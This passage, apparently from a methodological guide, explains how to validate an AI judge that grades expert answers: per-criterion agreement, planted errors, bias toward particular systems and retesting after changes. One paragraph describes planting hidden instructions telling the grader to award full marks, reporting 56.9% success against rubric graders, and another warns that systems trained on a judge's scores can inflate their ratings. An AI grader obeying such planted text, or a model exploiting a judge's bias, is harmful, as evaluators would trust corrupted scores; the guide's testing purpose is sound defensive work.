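A high overall agreement figure can hide poor performance on the criteria that matter most. If one criterion in 20 concerns a missing warning, a judge that marks only half of those correctly, but 95% of the others, will still be right on about 93% of all marks. The planner should calculate agreement separately for missing risks, accuracy and any rule that fails an answer outright, and compare each figure with the agreement between experts on the same criteria. Serious omissions are rare in ordinary answers, so she may have to add answers from which an expert has removed a warning.

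Planted faults can also test for the weaknesses that the Polish physician found. An expert takes an answer that meets every criterion and adds a wrong dose, an invented term or dangerous advice that the rubric doesn't mention. If the judge's verdict doesn't change, the rubric needs a general criterion for errors that the other criteria don't cover, or an expert has to check for them. The planner should also add hidden instructions to some answers, such as a sentence telling the grader to award full marks. Nagl reports that such attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time against graders that used rubrics.

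For the check by system, the planner subtracts each system's win rate with the experts from its win rate with the judge. If the new system wins 58% of comparisons with the experts and 66% with the judge, the judge favours it by eight points. She compares this difference with the second margin, which should be smaller than the gap between systems that would change her decision. If the judge and the experts choose differently on 30% of pairs, measuring the difference to within five points takes about 480 comparisons between the two systems. She should repeat the calculation for every system she intends to rank, because a judge can favour one system even if it is unbiased on the others.

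A judge from a developer whose systems are not in the test is safer. If every leading developer is represented, the planner can use several judges and ignore each judge's verdicts on answers from its own family. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels that span different families. But a panel can also combine its members' biases, as the clinical jury illustrates, so it needs the same test as a single judge.

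A judge that fails on some criteria may still be able to mark the others, while experts mark the ones it gets wrong. A judge that favours one system can still supply cheap labels for a corrected win rate, but its individual verdicts shouldn't replace experts' comparisons as training labels.

### Testing again when something changes

When a judge passes the test, the result applies only to that version of the judge, using that rubric on that set of systems. In *PRBench*, three models using the same rubrics reached kappas from 0.535 to 0.605, so the choice of judge affects the result. A planner can't assume that a newer model will mark in the same way, even if it is better at answering the questions. She should fix the exact version where the provider allows it, and have the judge mark some answers twice to see how much its verdicts vary between runs.

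The planner can test a new judge or rubric at little cost by running the judge on the pairs the experts have already compared and repeating the calculations. She should keep those pairs private, because a developer who trains on them could raise a system's score without improving its other answers. After revising the rubric several times on the same pairs, she will also need new pairs, because the rubric will have been fitted to the old ones.

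Testing the judge on a new system costs more, because experts have to compare new answers. Existing comparisons can't show whether the judge will be biased towards a newer system. The risk is greatest when the developer has trained that system on the judge's scores, because the bias may then grow with each version while the judge's agreement with the experts on the old comparisons stays the same.

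Feng and colleagues note that the cost of collecting new expert ratings makes it hard to keep an evaluation current as systems change. A planner can limit the cost by concentrating expert comparisons on systems that are close enough for the judge's lean to change the decision. If the judge puts a new system 25 points ahead and has never leaned by more than eight, a small sample of expert comparisons is enough to confirm the result. If it puts the new system three points ahead, the judge can't settle the choice, so experts have to compare the two systems.
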